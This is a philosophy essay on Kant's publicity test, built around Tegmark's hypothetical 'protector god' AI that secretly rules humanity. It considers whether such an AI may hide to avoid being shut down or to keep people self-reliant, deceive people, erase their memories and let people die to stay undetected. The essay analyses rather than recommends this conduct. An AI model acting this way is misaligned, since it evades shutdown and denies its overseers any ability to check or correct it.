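# Two reasons for keeping a benevolent policy secret: that people would object, and that knowing would change them

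## The hidden guardian and the publicity test

Under a publicity test in moral and political philosophy, a policy is wrong if it would fail once everyone knew the principle behind it. A minister who sells contracts to her friends depends on nobody finding out, and so does a state that signs a treaty intending to break it. In such cases, the need for secrecy looks like good evidence of wrongdoing. Immanuel Kant gave the test its best-known form in 1795 and explained it by the opposition that disclosure would provoke. But some policies would fail on disclosure even if nobody opposed them, and a few of those are meant to help people.

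A hidden guardian is a case of this sort. It is a powerful, benevolent agent that protects people and can choose whether they know of it. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) imagines twelve futures for humanity, one of which has a "protector god", a superintelligent AI (a machine far better than humans at intellectual work). This AI is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful and aims at human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It watches everything they do and acts through nudges too small to notice. Tegmark suggests that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. If an accidental nuclear war were about to start, it would step in, and people would attribute their escape to luck. It could also plant ideas for useful inventions in people's minds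 while they sleep.

Tegmark compares the protector god, which hides, with a "benevolent dictator", an AI that is just as friendly but perfectly visible. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the dictator scenario as one in which everybody knows that the AI runs society and most people think this is a good thing. So people may know about a powerful AI and not mind it. On Tegmark's account, the dictator flawlessly meets the needs at the bottom of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, such as food, shelter and safety. The protector god aims to meet a higher need, the feeling that one's life has meaning and purpose, and it hides for the sake of that feeling. The comparison is imperfect because the dictator also enforces strict rules, and people might miss their freedom under strict rules whoever imposed them. A better match is the "Nanny AI" of the researcher Ben Goertzel, which Tegmark describes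 as similar to the protector god except that it doesn't hide.

Tegmark says that the protector god lets some preventable suffering occur so that its existence does not become too obvious. If tumours regularly vanished the day after diagnosis and no aeroplane ever crashed, people would begin to suspect that something was protecting them. Tegmark compares the guardian to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, as the film *The Imitation Game* portrays them. They knew of German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only a fraction of what they knew, because acting on all of it would have revealed that they could read the messages. He also draws a comparison with the old theological puzzle of why a good god allows suffering, and his answer for the AI is that people who feel free are happier overall. But the suffering the guardian allows could outweigh that gain in happiness, and anyone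 it lets drown to stay hidden dies to preserve other people's sense of control.

People under a protector god also have much poorer technology than it could give them, since they can use only what they can reinvent and understand with a few hints. It may even slow their progress to keep its own technology far enough ahead to escape detection. In the version where people know about the AI before it goes into hiding, it erases that knowledge.

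### Two versions of the reason for hiding

Suppose that people find out about the guardian and want it gone. Some complain that nobody chose it. Tegmark expects some religious believers to disapprove of an AI that tries to outdo their god in goodness, and relatives of those it failed to rescue would also object. The objectors find and shut down the machines it runs on, and without its protection, more people die than before. The guardian hides because it foresees this outcome, which this report calls the shutdown case.

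The threat of shutdown gives a guardian a reason to hide only if the guardian is weaker than Tegmark's, so that people could shut it down, or is unwilling to fight them off. In an earlier chapter of Tegmark's book, a superintelligence named Prometheus escapes from the team that built it, and people who dislike what it does next cannot simply switch it off. An AI in that position has little to fear from disapproval. Of the two conditions, unwillingness to fight seems more natural in something benevolent.

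Suppose instead that people find out and are delighted, and nobody tries to switch the guardian off. Over the following years, though, they stop testing their smoke alarms and let the flood defences crumble, and fewer students take on the long training to become surgeons, because they expect the guardian to take care of these things. The guardian can make up for much of this neglect but perhaps not all of it, and the more it makes up for, the less people do. It foresaw this too, and hid for this reason alone. This is the passivity case. Tegmark's own reason for the hiding is closer to this case than to the other, although he is concerned with what people would feel rather than what they would do. In both his version and the passivity case, disclosure would do harm even if nobody disapproved of the guardian.

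By the publicity test, the policy is wrong in both cases, because it works only as long as people do not know of it. In the shutdown case, there is a possible reason for that verdict. The people who would shut the guardian down object to it, their objection may be sound, and a guardian that has to hide from sound objections is plausibly wronging the people who would raise them. In the passivity case, people have no such objection. They welcome the guardian, and they might go on welcoming it while their towns flooded. If the test is right to rule out the policy here, the reason must be something other than the resistance that disclosure would provoke. If there is no such reason, the test rules out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), a survey of the philosophical debate, treats the underlying issue as unsettled even for Kant's version of the test, because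 it is not clear why a policy that publicity would defeat must be unjust.

We can call the kind of secrecy in the shutdown case "objection-dependent" and the kind in the passivity case "effect-dependent". These labels are for convenience and are not standard terms in the literature.

### What would have to be public

The test examines a maxim, which states what an agent does, in what circumstances and for what purpose. The guardian's maxim might be "When people face a grave harm that they cannot avert, avert it for them, so that they stay safe and go on running their own lives." This maxim rightly leaves out secrecy. A maxim of the form "do this without anyone knowing" would fail the test simply because making it public would end the secrecy, and we would learn nothing about the guardian from that failure.

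Whether passivity would defeat a guardian's policy depends a good deal on the purpose in its maxim. If the guardian cares only about people's safety and can guarantee it, passivity would not defeat the policy, because people could neglect every precaution and come to no harm. Passivity could defeat it only if the guardian's power has limits or its purpose includes people's looking after themselves. Tegmark's protector god has almost unlimited power, so for a guardian like his the answer depends almost entirely on the purpose.

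A maxim is also more general than the acts that fall under it, so a policy can pass the publicity test even when particular acts under it have to be kept secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a state fighting a local mafia. If the police announce the date of a raid, the gang will leave before they arrive. A maxim that included the date would therefore fail the test, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can still announce that they raid criminal gangs without warning, and the raids will work. So the verdict depends on how much detail the maxim includes. More detail makes it more likely that publicity would defeat the policy, and the entry finds no settled rule for how much to include. The guardian's maxim, as worded above, is moderately detailed. Publicizing it wouldn't reveal any particular rescue, but anyone who learned that a guardian was acting on it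 would learn that a guardian exists, and in the passivity case that is enough to do the harm. A more general principle about when anyone may keep a policy secret might do better.

Actual publicity concerns what people know or can find out. Disputes over freedom-of-information laws are about this, and so was John Stuart Mill's 1861 argument that citizens should vote openly, under the eyes of others with a stake in the result. The publicity test, by contrast, is hypothetical. One supposes that people knew the maxim behind a policy, and works out whether the policy would still achieve its purpose. A guardian whose protection would work equally well in the open passes, even if it never tells anyone. Passing does not make it a good guardian, because the test, at least in Kant's version, can only rule policies out.

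"If people knew" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher David Luban, distinguishes general knowledge, where each person knows or could know the maxim, from mutual knowledge, where each also knows that the others know, and from a fuller publicity in which people debate what they know. The two reasons for secrecy seem to involve different kinds of knowledge. A man who learns that a guardian will catch him if he falls can grow careless at once, whatever his neighbours believe. Shutting the guardian down would probably take many people acting together, and for that each would want to know that the others knew about it too.

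It is also unclear which people we should imagine. On the encyclopedia's reading, Kant's test concerns an ideal and rational public, so a poll of actual citizens could not settle whether a policy passes. This might let the guardian pass in the shutdown case, if ideally rational people would see that it does them good and leave it running. It helps less in the passivity case, because only some of the carelessness that a guardian invites would be foolish. A second safeguard is worth less when a reliable rescuer is standing by, and a rational person may well stop maintaining it.

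### Concealment without deception

A fact is a secret only if someone intends to keep others from knowing it. Nobody knows how many fish there are in the Atlantic, but the number is not a secret, because nobody is keeping it from anyone.

The keeper of a secret can use concealment, which withholds the truth, or deception, which causes a false belief. An example of concealment in American law is the "Glomar response", in which a public authority refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. The citizen who asked for it doesn't learn whether it exists, but nobody has told him anything untrue. A guardian could treat all questions about itself in the same way. It would be deceiving people if it forged a medical report to explain a tyrant's death, or sent someone a vision of an angel to explain a rescue.

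Tegmark's protector god does not fit neatly into either concealment or deception. When people credit luck for a war the AI averted, they reach the false conclusion themselves, though the AI was counting on it. Erasing memories is harsher than withholding the truth, because it takes away a truth people already had. The hardest case to classify is a guardian that lets a ship sink because too many lucky escapes would look suspicious. It says nothing false, but it arranges the evidence to keep people believing something false, which is at least close to deception by the definitions just given. A guardian probably could not stay hidden for long by concealment alone. It still helps to start with one that does, which forges no evidence, erases no memories, and doesn't answer when people ask whether it exists, because if hiding is wrong even then, something other than lying must make it wrong.

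The guardian is also, by stipulation, benevolent and competent. It wants what is good for the people it protects and is not using their protection as cover for some other aim. Its rescues work, and it correctly predicts how people would react to learning about it, so in the passivity case they really would stop looking after themselves. Without these assumptions, the hiding could be quickly condemned on the grounds that a hidden power may be wicked or mistaken and nobody is in a position to notice. That worry is serious, and Tegmark, writing about the humans who might control a superintelligence, quotes Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt. But it applies to hidden powers whatever their reason for hiding, so it would obscure the difference between the shutdown case and the passivity case. The assumptions will come into question later, because people who do not know that a guardian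 exists cannot check whether it is benevolent or whether its forecast of their behaviour is right.

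## How to tell the two kinds of reason apart

The shutdown and passivity cases are easy to tell apart because the guardian has only one reason to hide in each. People who keep real secrets often have several. When a policy would fail if people knew about it, two questions help show why.

The effect question is whether the policy would still fail if people knew about it and nobody disapproved. The objection question is whether it would fail if people knew about it and acted on their disapproval, but otherwise behaved and felt as they do when they don't know about it.

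Here, disapproving of a policy just means being against it, whether because it is unjust or only because one will lose something by it. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

| Would it fail if people knew and nobody disapproved? | Would disapproval alone defeat it? | What the secrecy depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Objection only | An embezzling minister; an unannounced police raid; a guardian that people would shut down |
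| Yes | No | Effects only | A surprise party; a placebo that works through belief; a guardian whose people would grow careless |
| Yes | Yes | Either is enough alone | A surprise party for someone who hates parties |
| No | No | Both together, or no secrecy is needed | A guardian that can cope with resentful people or careless people but not both; a fire brigade |

The last row covers two different situations. In one, the policy needs no secrecy, as with a fire brigade, which works well when people know about it. In the other, the policy needs secrecy because disapproval and the other effects of knowledge would together defeat it, though neither would alone. Suppose that a guardian can cope with trouble from 30 people in every 100. If people knew of it, 20 would grow careless because they trusted it, and another 20 would obstruct it because they resented it. It could cope with either group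 but not both. Such a guardian could operate openly if it won over the people who resented it or found a way to keep the others careful. If each group were 35 in every 100, solving one of these problems would not help, because the other would still be enough to defeat it.

Disapproval can also limit the other effects of knowledge. People who distrust a guardian have a reason to keep testing their smoke alarms. If enough people distrusted it, it might operate openly without making many of them careless. The answer to the effect question would still be yes, because people with no misgivings would relax. So before we use the two questions, we have to check that the policy would fail if people knew about it and reacted as they actually would.

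The literature on publicity contains a similar contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's own examples of self-defeating policies depend on relations of power, while those of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick depend on people's motives and understanding.

### The simpler cases

If everyone knew that a minister was embezzling and nobody objected, she would keep the money. She needs secrecy only because people would object. Auditors would report her, and a court would make her repay the money. An auditor might report her without indignation, simply because it is his job, but the rules he applies exist to stop embezzlement, so we can count his report as an objection too.

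With a surprise party, the answers are the other way round. The guest of honour may be delighted to learn of the party, but he will no longer be surprised. Nobody can be surprised by what he already expects, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a forecast of his behaviour, whereas the passivity case depends on a forecast that can be wrong. If the guest hates parties and would stay at home if he knew, his friends have both reasons for secrecy, and either would be enough.

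A placebo is a slightly less clear case. Suppose a doctor gives a patient sugar pills for back pain and says they are a painkiller. If the pills help only because the patient believes this, they will stop helping when she learns the truth, even if she doesn't mind the deception. The only reason for secrecy is then the effect of knowing, although trials in which doctors gave placebos openly cast some doubt on whether the false belief is necessary.

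Medicine also has a case in which the law treats the two kinds of reason differently. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2015, concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who gave birth in 1999. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about her 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the mother's pelvis. It happened, and her son has cerebral palsy because he was short of oxygen during the birth. McLellan thought the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small. She testified that if she mentioned shoulder dystocia to diabetic patients, they would all ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in mothers' interests.

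The court held that McLellan should have told Montgomery about the risk. It accepted that a doctor may withhold information if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. This "therapeutic exception" concerns the effects of knowing, because the news could harm the patient even if she had no objection to the treatment. McLellan's reason was that patients who knew of the risk would reject the delivery she had planned. The court said that the exception does not allow doctors to prevent a choice merely because they think it is a bad one. It based its ruling on the patient's right to decide about her own treatment, so it was not applying Kant's test. But the case shows that people can keep a secret with good intentions and still do so because others would object.

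### Wrongdoers who evade

If the gang members didn't object to being raided, they would stay where they were even after an announcement, and the raid would succeed. The police therefore need secrecy because the gang would object, which puts the police in the same row of the table as the embezzling minister. That may seem unfair to the police, since the gang would resist the raid without having a justified complaint against it.

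Some evaders do not think the policy is wrong. In *Logically Private Laws*, MacIntosh (2019) argues that terrorists mostly agree that there should be laws against killing and that what they do is ordinarily wrong, but think their cause justifies breaking the law. Civil servants are a less extreme example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials who know citizens can request official documents may discuss awkward matters aloud rather than on paper. An official who does this may sincerely believe in open government.

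Gang members leave so that the raid will fail, whereas the guest of honour does nothing to spoil his surprise party. The broad meaning of disapproval captures this difference. If disapproval meant moral condemnation, cases like the raid would count as effect-dependent, alongside the party. The drawback of the broad meaning is that a secret can be objection-dependent without anyone having been wronged. To judge whether anyone has been, we would need to know something about the merits of the objection, and David Luban's account of when a policy's failure indicates injustice includes a condition of this kind.

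MacIntosh discusses laws that must stay secret both from wrongdoers who would evade them and from people who benefit from them but would mistakenly have them repealed. His example is an American president who secretly authorizes surveillance of all citizens after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Terrorists who knew would evade it, and citizens who knew would insist that it stop. Both reactions are objections, but justifying secrecy from terrorists does not justify keeping citizens in the dark. MacIntosh attributes the citizens' reaction to fading resolve. Some of them might reply that they have a sound objection to being spied on and that the secrecy keeps them from making it.

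A guardian with limited power could face the same problem. Assassins who knew about the guardian could plan around it, and few people would blame it for hiding from them. But it could hardly do that without also hiding from everyone else.

Some wrongdoers would ruin a policy by exploiting it rather than evading it. MacIntosh also imagines presidents who secretly pay terrorists to stop fighting and spend heavily on education and psychotherapy for potential enemies. He expects that if the policy became known, the public would object because they would want retaliation instead, and unscrupulous people would try to get a share of the benefits. The unscrupulous people would welcome the policy, but enough of them could bankrupt it even if nobody disapproved. Public anger alone could also end it, so this policy belongs in the row where either reason is enough.

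### People who can only be unhappy

Disapproval can thwart a guardian even if it is too powerful to shut down. Suppose that it aims at human happiness, as Tegmark's does. Many people who learned of it might hate living under a ruler that they did not choose and that watches everything they do. They can't stop it, so they don't try, but they are miserable. If there are enough of them, the guardian fails to achieve its aim.

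The two questions as worded above miss this failure. The answer to the effect question is no, because nobody would be miserable if nobody disapproved. Under the objection question, people can act on their disapproval but feel as they would if they didn't know about the policy. These people take no action, so the answer is again no. The policy then seems to need no secrecy, or to be at risk only from two causes combined, although disapproval alone would defeat it.

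The remedy is to count the distress that disapproval causes as one way disapproval can make a policy fail. The objection question is then whether the policy would fail if people knew of it and disapproved, with everything they would do and feel as a result, but nothing else changed. This guardian's policy would fail, so its secrecy depends on objection.

People's distress can make a policy fail only if how they feel is part of the policy's purpose. An embezzling minister does not need taxpayers to be happy. So even powerless people can defeat a benevolent ruler's policy by being distressed by it, but not a selfish ruler's. More power would not protect the benevolent ruler's policy unless the ruler used that power to change people's minds.

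Some of the distress that follows disclosure has nothing to do with disapproval. A patient may despair at the news that she is dying without objecting to the doctor who tells her. Similarly, someone might think the guardian entirely right to protect people and still feel that her own efforts matter less than she had supposed. We can test whether her distress comes from disapproval by asking whether it would go away if she stopped objecting to the guardian. Resentment of an unchosen ruler would go away, but a sense of pointlessness would probably remain, and it may have been why she objected in the first place. Tegmark's worry about the loss of meaning is therefore a worry about the effects of knowing. Many people would presumably have both feelings and might be unable to say how much of their unhappiness came from each.

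### Passivity as protest

To classify a secret, we need to know both what people would do after disclosure and why they would do it. In the passivity case, people neglect their flood defences because they trust the guardian. Other people might neglect theirs in protest, because they think that nobody should rule them without their consent and they know that the guardian wants them to look after themselves. The walls would crumble in both cases, but the protesters would go on repairing theirs if they did not disapprove of the guardian, so in their case the secrecy depends on objection.

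This protest resembles a hunger strike, which puts pressure only on someone who cares whether the striker lives. Like any other form of passivity, it would not defeat a guardian that cared only about safety and could guarantee it.

The guardian might end the protest by addressing the complaint behind it, for example by letting people vote on what it does. But people who neglect the walls because they trust the guardian would still neglect them after the vote, and might even become more careless, since a guardian that answered to voters could seem more dependable.

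Resignation lies between protest and trust. A man might say of the guardian, "It decides everything anyway, so it can mend the wall." He may be complaining, or he may have concluded that nobody needs his work any more, and he may not know which. If he would pick up his tools again once he accepted the guardian's rule, he was protesting. If he would still leave the wall alone, but with an easier mind, he was relying on the guardian. A population would include both sorts of people, and the policy could fall in any row of the table depending on how many there were of each.

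### Objections that would not defeat the policy

Many policies work in public even though people object to them. Drivers complain about speed cameras but still slow down for them. People could therefore object to a policy if they knew of it without their objection defeating it. Secrecy is objection-dependent only if the objection would defeat the policy.

Suppose that in the passivity case most people are delighted with the guardian, but the relatives of those it let die are furious. The relatives are too few to shut it down, and their anger and grief do not cancel out the good it does. It still has to hide, because everyone else would grow careless if they knew about it. The relatives may have the most serious complaint against the guardian, but its secrecy does not depend on that complaint. Pointing out that it hides for another reason would not answer them, either. The same is true of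 people who welcome the protection and resent only the concealment. Their resentment would make the secrecy objection-dependent only if it were enough to defeat the policy.

Arguments about government secrecy often mention the two claims together. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Afghan war documents point to overuse of government secrecy* (2010) says officials should not classify information just because it is embarrassing or because its release might hinder the administration's objectives. Embarrassing information provokes objection, but releasing it may leave the policy intact. If release would hinder the objectives, the policy depends partly on secrecy, but that could be because people would oppose it or for some other reason.

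### Which reason the agent is acting on

The two questions are about what would defeat a policy, not about an agent's motive for hiding it. A government might conceal a programme because it expects protests, even though the public would have welcomed it. The guardian doesn't make this mistake, since by stipulation it correctly predicts how people would react. But even an agent that makes no mistakes may have several motives and report only one.

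An agent can most easily hide one reason for secrecy when either would be enough alone, because it can then truthfully give the other. "They would grow careless if they knew" is more flattering than "They would stop me if they knew", and an agent might come to believe that the flattering reason is the one it acts on.

Even a candid person's motives can be hard to separate. McLellan decided against a further scan late in Montgomery's pregnancy because she felt that information about the baby's size was making her patient anxious, which is a reason about the effects of knowing. But the anxiety was about whether Montgomery could deliver the baby vaginally, and a more anxious patient might have asked for the caesarean section that McLellan thought unwise. Concern for her patient's peace of mind and a preference for vaginal delivery would both have given McLellan reason not to order the scan.

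A government's motives are even harder to judge from outside. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) recalls that the British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, saying that secrecy was necessary for effective Cabinet government. Presumably it meant that ministers would speak less freely if they expected publication, which could be true even if the whole country supported the decision. But many people opposed the war, and the minutes might have given them new grounds for complaint. The government may have had no other reason than the one it gave, but its refusal would have looked the same if it had also wanted to avoid criticism.

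An official may also mislead people about whose objection he fears, for instance by talking about enemies when he is worried about voters. In 1971 the American government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the government's secret brief to the Supreme Court identified 11 items whose disclosure would cause irreparable damage to national security. Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets* says that the government never proved the slightest harm. This gives us some reason to ask whether the officials were also worried about the American public, though it does not show that they were insincere, because people can honestly fear a harm that never comes.

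Some rules about secrecy depend on motive. An American executive order prohibited officials from classifying information in order to conceal violations of the law. In a case about transcripts of detainee tribunals, a federal judge indicated that officials could classify information revealing a violation, as long as their purpose was not to conceal it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Violations of Law May Be Classified, Court Rules* (2008) comments that this view all but nullifies the prohibition. An official who has both a permitted purpose and a forbidden one can get around the prohibition by mentioning only the permitted one.

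One way to check a stated reason is to ask whether the agent would reveal the secret if that reason no longer applied. A guardian that says it hides only to keep people careful should be willing to show itself once it learns they would stay careful anyway. If it stays hidden because they might shut it down, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

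## Kant's argument from resistance to injustice

Kant set out his publicity test in 1795, in the second appendix to an essay on how states might end war. In Jonathan Bennett's translation, *Toward Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 2010), the test is that all actions affecting the rights of others are unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicness". Because it covers only actions that affect other people's rights, it presumably doesn't apply to a surprise party, and it might not apply to a guardian that only pulled children out of rivers. It does apply to a guardian that watches everyone, slows down science and arranges the deaths of dictators.

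Kant justifies the formula in one dense sentence, which we can break into steps:

1. If I openly declared my maxim, I would defeat my own purpose, so I have to keep it secret to succeed.
2. If I openly declared it, I would inevitably provoke everyone to oppose my project.
3. Opposition that is necessary and universal, and that I can foresee a priori (by reasoning alone, without observing how people behave), can come only from the injustice with which my maxim threatens everyone.
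4. So my maxim is unjust.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Without step 2, there is no opposition for step 3 to explain, and we know only that I have a motive for secrecy, as do friends planning a surprise party. So although Kant mentions two conditions, that disclosure would defeat the agent's purpose and that it would provoke universal opposition, only the second is evidence of injustice.

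English translations of the sentence differ a little. In Bennett's, Kant lists conditions and calls a maxim unjust if it meets all of them. In the older translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kant says that a maxim which disclosure would defeat must stay secret to succeed and, separately, that universal opposition to a maxim is due only to its injustice. In neither version does he say that needing secrecy is enough to make a maxim unjust.

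The formula itself is less definite, because a maxim can be inconsistent with publicity in more than one way. On a broad reading, a maxim is inconsistent with publicity if disclosure would defeat its purpose in any way, while a narrow reading requires that disclosure defeat it by provoking universal opposition. The broad reading condemns the guardian in the passivity case, but the narrow reading does not, because the people there welcome it.

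The narrow reading may not condemn the guardian in the shutdown case either, because Kant's third step concerns opposition from everyone, and a determined minority could find the guardian's machines and switch them off. For the same reason, the narrow reading allows an unannounced police raid, which only the gang opposes, and it allows a family to hide refugees from a murderous government. The broad reading condemns the family, because the police would come as soon as the family announced what it was doing.

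*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), a series of posts on a Kant blog, also finds two arguments in his justification, one from the need for secrecy and one from opposition. The posts question the first argument because armies use secret agents in combat. That example might not have persuaded Kant. Earlier in the same essay, he says states should give up assassins and poisoners even in wartime, and he also objects to spies, because he thinks such practices carry over into peacetime and spoil it.

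### Kant's four examples

Kant applies the test to one question about politics within a state and three about relations between states. The first is whether a people may rebel against a tyrant. Kant grants that the tyrant has violated the people's rights and that deposing him does him no injustice. He still thinks rebellion is wrong, and he offers the test as a way to settle the question without a long legal dispute. The test is whether a people about to found a state would dare to announce that they will sometimes use force against its head. If they did, they would be claiming power over him, and he would not be its head. There would then be no state, so the announcement would defeat their aim of founding one.

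Disclosure alone defeats the maxim here, as it does with the surprise party, even if nobody objects. A ruler cannot be supreme over people who have announced that they may overrule him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument depends on two assumptions, that the head of a state must have absolute power and that no state can do without such a head. But many existing states let a court or a parliament remove the head of government. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* defends Kant by finding a deeper argument behind this one. A people has a common will only once it has founded a state, so a right of revolt would be a right to return to lawlessness, which no shared law could include. This may be a reason against rebellion, but it depends very little on publicity.

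Kant also says that a ruler can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any revolt, because he is too strong for the announcement to harm him. Rebels who announced their own plans would be crushed. This time the rebels' maxim fails because the tyrant objects, but Kant has already said that deposing him does him no injustice. The tyrant's resistance is evidence of his military strength rather than of any injustice by the rebels.

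In the second example, a state has promised another state help, money or a province, and then finds that keeping the promise would endanger its own survival. Its ruler reasons that he has two roles. As sovereign he answers to nobody, but as the state's highest official he answers to the state, so as an official he may release the state from what he promised as sovereign. Kant replies that if a state published this policy, other states would avoid it or form alliances to resist it. Either reaction could defeat the policy. Forming an alliance against the state is an objection, but avoiding it need not be, because a state that followed the same policy and thought it fair would still see no point in giving anything in return for a promise that the other side might drop.

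Of the four examples, this one best supports the broad reading. The loss of trust does not depend on disapproval, yet it seems to reveal a wrong. The promise-breaker succeeds only while others believe something false, and they are worse off for believing it. The guardian in the passivity case also relies on a false belief, that nobody will come to the rescue, but people are better off for holding it. So perhaps the promise-breaker is at fault because it harms those it keeps in ignorance, and its reliance on their ignorance would otherwise be innocent.

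Kant had already discussed false promises in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, and *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* compares the two discussions. In the *Groundwork* he argues first that if everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would collapse, and later that the recipient of a false promise could not agree to be treated that way. The first argument concerns an effect, because people would stop believing promises whether or not they disapproved of breaking them. The second is closer to an objection. The difference matters in the passivity case, where disclosure has a damaging effect but people might well agree to the protection.

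In the third example, a state has grown so strong that it frightens its neighbours, though it has not harmed them, and Kant considers whether they may join forces and attack it first. He answers that if they announced this policy, the stronger state would strike before they did, and their alliance would be a feeble defence against an enemy that knew how to divide its opponents. The policy fails because the strong state would object to it, since a state that did not mind being attacked would have no reason to strike first. The objection is sound here because the strong state has injured nobody. But a state that had been planning to conquer its neighbours would strike just as readily, so disclosure would defeat their plan in the same way, even though the plan would then look much more like self-defence.

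In the last example, a small state cuts a large one's territory in two, and the large state cannot survive unless its territory is continuous. Kant asks whether the large state may absorb the small one. He says that if this maxim became known, the small states would unite early on, or other powers would fight over the prey. The small states would be defending themselves against a wrong, but the other powers would only want the land for themselves, so their resistance is no evidence either way about whether the annexation is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a large state may know that nobody is likely to intervene, and mentions Cuba and Chechnya as examples. Such a state could publish its maxim and annex its neighbour anyway.

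*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* suggests what Kant might have said instead. Unlike universal false promising, the practice of large states openly swallowing small ones would not defeat itself. But publicity would reveal that no state's survival was guaranteed, and no state could want to live on those terms. This is a better explanation of why the practice is wrong, because it holds even when nobody is strong enough to intervene.

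This reading also helps explain the word "universal". In Kant's examples, resistance comes only from the tyrant, the strong neighbour, or the small states that expect to be next. But the maxims are general, so any state might one day be the one that relied on a broken promise or lay in a larger state's way. In that sense everyone has a reason to oppose the maxim, even if only a few would resist a particular act. This explanation works well for promises and annexation but less well for rebellion, since most people will never be tyrants. A defender would have to say that rebellion threatens everyone with lawlessness. In each case the argument is about what people have reason to oppose, and Kant's predictions of alliances and first strikes add little to it.

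### Power that has no need to hide

Kant warns that passing the publicity test does not show that a maxim is just, since someone with decisively superior power does not need to conceal his plans. Disclosure can defeat a plan through resistance only if those who resist are able to stop it. Suppose that a state wants to absorb its neighbour, but others could prevent this. Fifty years later it still wants to, and nobody can stop it. Disclosure would have defeated the plan earlier but would not defeat it now, although the wrong to the neighbour is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims may pass the test.

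Kant can accept that strength can help an unjust maxim pass the test, because he claims only that failing it shows injustice. But on the broad reading, a just maxim can also fail because the people acting on it are weak, as with the family that hides refugees. On that reading, neither passing nor failing reliably shows whether a maxim is just.

Kant also proposes a second, affirmative principle, that any maxim which needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. A despot can act publicly but seldom needs to, so strength alone does not satisfy this principle. Kant reasons that a policy which can succeed only in the open must serve the happiness that everyone wants and remove people's distrust. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* considers this the more important principle, since the negative one can never assure us that anything is just. The affirmative principle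 does not support a hidden guardian, because the guardian's maxim needs secrecy. But needing publicity is sufficient for a maxim to be right, not necessary, so failing to satisfy the principle does not by itself make the guardian wrong.

Tegmark's protector god has decisively superior power in Kant's sense, so if it hides, it must have some reason other than fear of being shut down. One possibility is that people would be miserable if they knew they had a ruler they never chose, which would defeat a policy aimed at their happiness. Kant's remark therefore holds only for powers that do not aim at the contentment of the people under them. In the same appendix, he says that the proper task of politics is to make the public satisfied with its condition. A ruler that took this task seriously might have a reason to hide, however strong it was. If everyone would hate being ruled in this way, the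 guardian is wrong on the narrow reading, for something like Kant's own reason.

The other possibility is that the guardian hides only because of the effects of knowing, such as carelessness or a loss of purpose. Kant knew of reasons like this, since he defended God's hiddenness by its effect on human motives. Disclosure would defeat the guardian's policy, so the guardian does not pass the test as a fire brigade does. On the broad reading it fails. But Kant thought failure was a sign of injustice because injustice provokes opposition, and in this case there is none. The broad reading therefore counts the guardian as unjust for a reason that doesn't apply to it. On the narrow reading, the test gives us no reason to think the guardian either just or unjust.

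### Luban's condition

The objection to the broad reading is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*, David Luban credits it to the philosopher Singer, who asked why it should count morally against a maxim merely that publicity would defeat it. Kant gives no answer and compares his principle to an axiom, which is certain but unprovable.

In his chapter *The Publicity Principle* (1996), Luban suggests that when disclosure would defeat a maxim, this is a sign of injustice only if the cause of the defeat rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this suggestion with approval. If a moral doctrine would fail in public merely because people prefer simple or undemanding doctrines, its failure would hardly be relevant to whether it was just.

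Most of Kant's verdicts survive this change. Other states have good grounds for distrusting a promise-breaker. A state that has injured nobody may defend itself against an attack. Small states are entitled to unite against annexation, and the condition only requires that the resistance rest partly on good grounds, so it doesn't matter that rival powers would act out of greed. The verdict on rebellion changes, at least so far as it rests on the ruler's power to crush a revolt, because a tyrant has no good grounds for crushing one. Many readers will count that in Luban's favour. The condition also clears police who raid a gang without warning.

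Whether the guardian's need for secrecy is a sign of injustice depends largely on what "morally justifiable grounds" means. If people have such grounds whenever they do nothing wrong in reacting as they do, passivity may well qualify. A man who stops repairing a flood wall because a reliable rescuer is standing by, and spends the time with his children, has done nothing wrong. The guardian's need to hide from him would then be a sign of injustice, which is hard to believe, since he has no complaint against the guardian. The example of people who like simple doctrines suggests a stricter meaning, because there is nothing wrong with liking simplicity either. The grounds presumably have to count against the policy itself.

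On the stricter meaning, passivity is not a sign of injustice, because people who let the walls crumble because they trust the guardian are saving themselves work and have no complaint. Extra risk-taking is not a sign either, because a climber who leaves her rope at home expecting the guardian to catch her has no grievance against it. Loss of meaning is harder to classify. A woman who has simply lost heart has no moral ground for objecting to the guardian, but she may have one if she lost heart because it took over choices that were hers to make. People who are miserable because they never chose their ruler have a moral ground if ruling them without their consent wrongs them.

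These answers depend on moral judgements that the test doesn't supply. We cannot tell whether the miserable people's grounds are good until we know whether ruling them without their consent is wrong, which is a large part of what we wanted to use the test to decide. This makes the test harder to apply than Kant had promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes raise the question of whether the publicity test can be made richer without losing its value as an independent check on maxims, and Luban's condition seems to lose some of that independence. The condition is still a useful guide to inquiry, because when officials say that disclosure would ruin their policy, we can ask who would ruin it and whether those people would have a good reason.

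### An ideal and rational public

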